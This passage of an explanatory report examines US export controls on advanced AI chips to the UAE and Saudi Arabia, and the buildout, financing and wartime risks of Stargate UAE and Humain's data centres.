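A model's weights (its trained parameters) are a particular concern because anyone who copies them can run the model elsewhere. The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some advanced models' weights, but Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule abolished that control category. Protecting the weights therefore depends heavily on the security of G42 and the American companies that use its data centres. Just Security argues that the July rule made theft harder to prevent, because the US government now has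 less legal authority over these sites and can see less of what happens in them.

### For and against selling to the Gulf

Helberg's first argument for selling was the UAE's value as a partner. He told Congress that it had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States and had worked to address American concerns about particular transactions with China. He also said that such concerns arise with most US partners, including Canada. Microsoft and Nvidia opposed the Biden-era restrictions for a different reason, arguing that allies unable to buy American technology would turn to China.

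Xiao's remark in 2023 that Chinese companies were not leaders in AI somewhat weakens the companies' argument, but Chinese models have improved a great deal since then, so the threat may be more credible now. Washington can also impose conditions more easily on a buyer who wants American chips than on one who has found another supplier. G42 would have had little reason to remove its Huawei equipment if Washington had simply refused to sell.

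The critics mostly accept that the UAE is a useful partner but think the July rule gave away too much. Just Security found no new Emirati security commitments and no visible concessions on relations with China or Russia. It argues that control over computing power may become one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, and that the administration gave some of it up for very little. This may understate what Washington gained, since the UAE had already supported the American campaign against Iran and G42 had already made its main concessions. But those earlier concessions do not explain why BIS needed to drop the licence requirement in July.

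Warren objects that the UAE is the only country in group A:5 that belongs to none of the four multilateral export-control regimes, through which governments coordinate their restrictions. Her letter also cites a Politico report that the administration overruled career staff who had warned that the technology could reach China. An export control officer in the UAE can reduce that risk, but one office has limited capacity to check a trade hub of this size.

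In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security began considering applications to sell Nvidia's H200 directly to Chinese customers, case by case. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a Washington think tank, criticised such sales because of the buyers' ties to Chinese security services and a shortage of AI computing in the United States. Tight controls in Abu Dhabi achieve less if Chinese companies can legally buy H200s at home, although they still matter for newer chips such as the GB300.

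### The World Liberty Financial dispute

Another objection concerns the president's family business. Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee say that four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, a company associated with Sheikh Tahnoon agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial for about $500 million. Trump and his sons had launched the cryptocurrency company with Steve Witkoff, later the president's Middle East envoy, and Witkoff's sons. Trump family entities reportedly received at least $187 million up front. Xiao and G42's general counsel later joined World Liberty's board.

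The business links continued after Trump took office. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. Senate Banking Democrats list ten later policy actions that they say benefited the UAE, including the approval of chips for G42, and argue that the sequence raises the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. House Oversight Democrats (2026) asked the Commerce Department's acting inspector general to investigate conflicts of interest. Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office announced plans for a House investigation once Democrats have a majority (*Kamlager-Dove Pursues Investigation into Corrupt Trump, UAE AI Chip Deal*, 2026).

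Helberg rejected the allegation at the February hearing. He said it wrongly assumed the UAE could not have obtained the technology otherwise, even though the United States wants to export AI chips. He added that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its China ties, and that officials had done thorough due diligence.

TNW notes that there has been no finding of improper conduct by any party. The known payments financially connect the president's family to the chairman of a company seeking government approval, but do not show that the money caused the approval. Other plausible reasons include the administration's wish to sell chips and the UAE's help against Iran. Helberg's answer supports those explanations but does not remove the conflict of interest.

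### Pending bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to put tighter chip controls into law. *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk* (Hancock, 2026) reports that turmoil at Nvidia in November, when its chief executive Jensen Huang fell from power, gave them a new chance to do so. Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer urged Congress to pass three bills: the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, called for chip controls in the annual defence bill.

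As introduced, the Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have location verification. That would help against diversion in both Gulf states but would not reveal who was using a chip remotely. The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review chip sales to China and other adversaries, so it would affect the Gulf less directly. Sam Winter-Levy of the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace expects Nvidia to honour its existing Gulf contracts whatever happens, but to pay more attention to compliance and announce fewer large deals.

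## How much of Stargate UAE and Humain has been built?

Very little of the computing capacity that G42 and Humain have announced was demonstrably running by early December 2026. The first 200 MW of the Abu Dhabi campus was due before the end of the year, but its opening had not been publicly confirmed. Humain operates a small AI cloud. News coverage often conflates company announcements, US chip approvals, secured funding and running machines.

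| | Abu Dhabi campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW, including the 1 GW Stargate UAE | 3 GW by 2030, over 6 GW by 2034 |
| Approved | Up to 35,000 GB300s for G42 in November 2025; no licence needed since July 2026 | Up to 35,000 GB300s in November 2025; further purchases need a licence |
| Financed | Reported cost of $30 billion for the first 1 GW; no public breakdown of who pays | About $2.6 billion from Aramco and up to $667 million in loans; a $2.5 billion fund is planned |
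| Running | First 200 MW unconfirmed | An AI cloud due to reach 35.1 MW by 2027; total capacity unclear |

### The campus and its first gigawatt

The Emirati and American presidents unveiled the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi on 15 May 2025. The plan was for 5 GW of data centres on a 10-square-mile (26-square-kilometre) site, powered by nuclear, solar and gas. At full capacity, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

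Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the campus. It is named after Stargate, the American data-centre venture of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment group SoftBank. Khazna, G42's data-centre developer, is building Stargate UAE. Tech Gist Africa (2025) reports that OpenAI and Oracle will operate the cluster and that Nvidia is supplying its GB300 systems. SoftBank and the network-equipment maker Cisco are also partners. The first phase costs about $30 billion, according to the Reuters report *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026). The UAE also agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

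Most of the direct users will be American. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) says the computing is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Emirati ministries and businesses can still buy computing from those companies, and Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, says Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect all of them to the most advanced models. The arrangement benefits Washington because an American company will usually check who the final customer is.

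The department also presents the location as an advantage, because users get faster responses from a nearby data centre and nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia* (2025) puts that population at 2.9 billion, which is closer to a third. Distance matters much less for training a model, so the campus has to compete for that work mainly on price and on how soon it can supply power.

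### How many chips, and how much power would they use?

Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the country would get the rest. The 500,000 figure was a limit on future sales, and nobody had ordered chips on that scale.

On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain each to buy chips with the computing power of up to 35,000 GB300s. Both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). This was the first large approval for G42, and it covered about a third of the company's reported share for a single year.

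The power these chips would draw gives a sense of how far they would go. The research firm TrendForce estimates that a GB300 server with 72 chips uses about 140 kilowatts, as Merit Street Media's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* reports. That is about 1.9 kilowatts per processor, including its share of the server's other parts. For 35,000 processors:

35,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kilowatts ≈ 68,000 kilowatts, or 68 MW.

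This would use about a third of the power capacity of a 200 MW data centre and 7% of a 1 GW one. The estimate assumes each GB300 is one processor, but Nvidia also uses the name for a module with two Blackwell processors and one conventional processor. If the approval was for modules, each company could buy 70,000 Blackwell processors, which would draw about 136 MW, or roughly two-thirds of 200 MW and 14% of 1 GW. The lower figure seems more likely, since TrendForce counts 72 chips to a server and reports of the approval also refer to chips or processors.

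Neither figure includes cooling. Humain's latest plan with Nvidia is for about 27,000 processors and up to 84 MW, which works out at 3.1 kilowatts per processor. At that rate, 35,000 processors would need about 109 MW. However, the 3.1 kilowatts may include cooling, and some of the processors in the plan are from a newer generation.

By TrendForce's figure, the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would take about 103,000 processors and the full 1 GW about 514,000. The reported framework would have supplied enough processors for roughly one new gigawatt a year, including 200 MW from G42's own share. If the November approval counted single processors, it could not have filled even the first 200 MW, although OpenAI's American partners could obtain chips under their own approvals. G42 has been able to buy chips without a licence since July, so for now its limits are supply, money and construction.

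### Is the first 200 MW running?

Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, said in December 2025 that more than 5,000 workers were on site at Stargate UAE and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. He expected the first 200 MW to be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025).

That date slipped, and by June 2026 the campus was expected to open "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). Khazna said in September that it was still aiming for the fourth quarter, and on 26 October EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still listed the opening as expected in 2026. A December opening would miss Al Mubarak's date but meet the partners' original promise that the first 200 MW would start in 2026.

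The best outside tracker, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), was updated on 23 November and lists the site as under construction with 0 MW running. But its latest satellite image is a year old, so it can't show how much has been built since. The image shows two partly complete buildings, which Epoch AI expects to hold 100 MW each, and no clear sign of work on any others. Epoch AI projected that both would be operating by 1 December 2026, based on a similar data centre in the emirate of Ajman that was more than a year behind schedule.

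Epoch AI's median estimate for the full 1 GW is January 2028. This assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings will each take about a year and a half to build, with start dates spread over several months. Epoch AI does not mention the war with Iran in its estimate.

Even a 200 MW site would be modest by current standards. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest operating site, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, at about 1,037 MW. Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, has about 824 MW. A completed Stargate UAE would match today's largest sites, but it won't be finished until about 2028, and the largest sites will probably be bigger by then.

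### What the war with Iran changed

When the war began in February 2026, Iran responded to American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. The attacks were a new kind of risk for companies that had thought of the Gulf mainly as a source of cheap power and quick permits.

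In April, Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that included a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war.

Emirati authorities have since been rethinking the campus. Four people told Reuters that it will probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering putting some of them underground, and those with the most sensitive data, such as military records, inside mountains in the north and north-east. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, electronic jamming and probably blast-resistant concrete. Two of the sources said the first phase should go ahead at the original site with some added protection. Reuters could not establish how close the government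 was to a final plan, or how the changes would affect the project's cost and schedule.

G42 replied that work was progressing as planned but that the details were "subject to continuous review". OpenAI said it was making good progress. These statements are compatible with the Reuters account, because construction of the first gigawatt can continue while the government revises the plans for the other four. They do not show that the whole 5 GW campus is on schedule, and the partners have never published dates for most of it.

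Spreading the campus across several sites would make it harder for one attack to disable everything. But each site would need its own grid connection, backup power and security, which would raise the cost. Splitting the campus would also make it less useful for training the largest models, because the processors in a training run constantly exchange data and work best close together. Answering users' requests is easier to spread across sites, and that is the work the American government described when it announced the campus.

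### What Humain has promised and what it is building

In 2025, Humain planned to build 1.9 GW of data centre capacity by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034. By November 2026 it had raised the 2030 target to 3 GW, according to Arab News. All Saudi data centres had a total capacity of 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official figures. To meet its 2030 target, Humain would have to build more than six times that total in about four years.

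Humain's early deadlines suggest caution. RCR Wireless' *Humain to launch DCs with US chips in early 2026* described plans to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in early 2026, of up to 100 MW each, with a first batch of 18,000 Nvidia chips. In February 2026 Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, announced the delivery of equipment from the American chip company Qualcomm to a site still under construction, according to *Humain Acquires 211 Plots in Saudi Arabia for Data Center Development* (Oladimeji, 2026).

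Around the start of September, Humain launched an AI cloud that uses Nvidia chips. It plans to expand the service to 35.1 MW by 2027, according to Sharikat Mubasher's *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA powered AI cloud in Saudi Arabia* (2026), so its current capacity must be smaller. Humain also has older data centres, but it is unclear how much of their capacity is suitable for AI.

The biggest sites are at an early stage. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon on the Red Sea, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026). Humain's planned 6 GW campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh, is to have six 1 GW plots on 24 square kilometres. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reports that in October the company was seeking a contractor for a 100 MW data centre there, at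 an estimated cost of $1 billion excluding chips. If construction takes the year and a half that Epoch AI allows for a similar building in Abu Dhabi, the Al-Saad data centre is unlikely to open before mid-2028.

The chip deals are far larger than anything under construction:

- In November 2025 Humain said it planned to deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia chips. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA* makes clear that this was over three years and included sites in the United States. By TrendForce's figure, that many GB300s would use nearly 1.2 GW.
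- Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data centre for his company xAI during the same visit to Washington. It rests on a framework agreement, according to Parvathy S (2026), in *HUMAIN & xAI Partner to Develop Data Center in Saudi Arabia*, and the companies did not name a site at the time.
- Fortune (2025) lists a $10 billion deal with Nvidia's rival AMD for 500 MW within five years, and one with Qualcomm for 200 MW starting in 2026.

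These figures overlap, since the xAI data centre would use Nvidia chips, so adding them together would exaggerate the plans.

Under a more specific deal in October 2026, Humain and Nvidia plan to install about 27,000 processors, less than 5% of the 600,000, in phases starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) says the first will be Blackwell Ultra processors, the kind in GB300 systems, with the newer Vera Rubin systems following in 2027. The announcement gave no contract value, so it is hard to tell how much of this is a firm order. The total is below the 35,000 processors Washington approved, but the approval is measured in computing power, and each Rubin processor would use up more of that allowance than a GB300.

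### Where Humain's money is coming from

Aramco's cash contribution of about $2.6 billion for its 49% stake is the largest recent sum. In November, the state's National Infrastructure Fund added loans of up to $667 million. These follow a January framework for up to $1.2 billion in financing and 250 MW of capacity, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

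Less than half of the borrowed money is meant for chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) divides the loans into up to $293 million for processors, enough for about 25 MW, and up to $373 million for substations, power lines and grid connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. Nexithon Technologies interprets this as a bet that grid connections will become the main bottleneck. Semafor's *PIF's AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity* gives that view some support, reporting that in August 2025 Humain had secured electricity for one 100 MW data centre and was still negotiating for the rest. Building the grid first also makes sense for a company that still needs a licence for each large chip purchase.

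Humain also hopes to raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors for a data centre fund, separate from its planned venture fund. Amin wants to list Humain's shares later, by 2029. Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates told Hancock that outside investors could also prepare Humain for an arrangement with Washington like G42's.

Humain has yet to secure most of the money it needs to meet its targets for 2030. Reuters' figure for Stargate UAE works out at $30 million per megawatt, and Epoch AI's estimate, which includes the chips, at about $38 million. At those prices, 3 GW would cost between $90 billion and $114 billion. Aramco's cash, the loans and the planned fund come to about $5.8 billion, enough for 150 to 190 MW. Humain can also borrow against its data centres, and some tenants may bring their own chips. PIF can put in more, although it has told its companies to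 rely less on the state.

### Will the customers come?

Lenders will want to see long contracts with tenants. In September 2025 G42 had a committed user for only 1 GW of the 5 GW campus. It was negotiating with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. The following month, Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) described its talks with Google and Microsoft as advanced. G42 was also planning "digital embassies", in which foreign governments would keep their data in the UAE to protect it from disasters and cybercrime at home. These will be harder to sell now that missiles have hit data centres in the country.

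Humain's Amin said in August 2025 that the company's existing data centres and those under construction had sold out. Humain had not disclosed their size, so this is weak evidence of demand for several gigawatts. Most of the customers known since then are small or have not made a firm commitment. The October plan includes 50 MW for an American company that The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) does not name. The cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for 50 MW at Oxagon, according to Baxtel's *Saudi Arabia Data Center Market*. With xAI's 500 MW, the total is 600 MW, a fifth of the 2030 target, and most of it depends on agreements that leave the final contracts for later.

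The war has made Western companies' intentions harder to judge. In a Bloomberg report that the Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah published in September, Winston Ma, an investor and professor at New York University, predicted that the big cloud companies would spread their data centres more widely as a hedge. He warned that without long-term commitments from them, the Gulf projects could end up as expensive buildings without servers. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other foreign Stargate sites, and the Abu Dhabi project has reportedly stopped using the Stargate name for its first phase. The name change does not mean that OpenAI is leaving, but the company would say only that it was making good progress.

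Khazna replied that it had seen no slowdown in demand or in customers' confidence, and Humain said its own schedule was unaffected. Both have an obvious interest in saying so, but some outside evidence supports them. Amazon, whose buildings Iran hit, has since promised up to 50 MW in Saudi Arabia's first "AI zone" by 2028. Gulf funds are also among the main investors in OpenAI and Anthropic, which gives the American companies a reason to stay on good terms with the Gulf states. Jacopo Piccilli of FTI Capital Advisors, who advises data-centre operators in the region, says the war has not deterred local investors. Some foreign investors are carrying on much as before, while others are waiting to see what happens.
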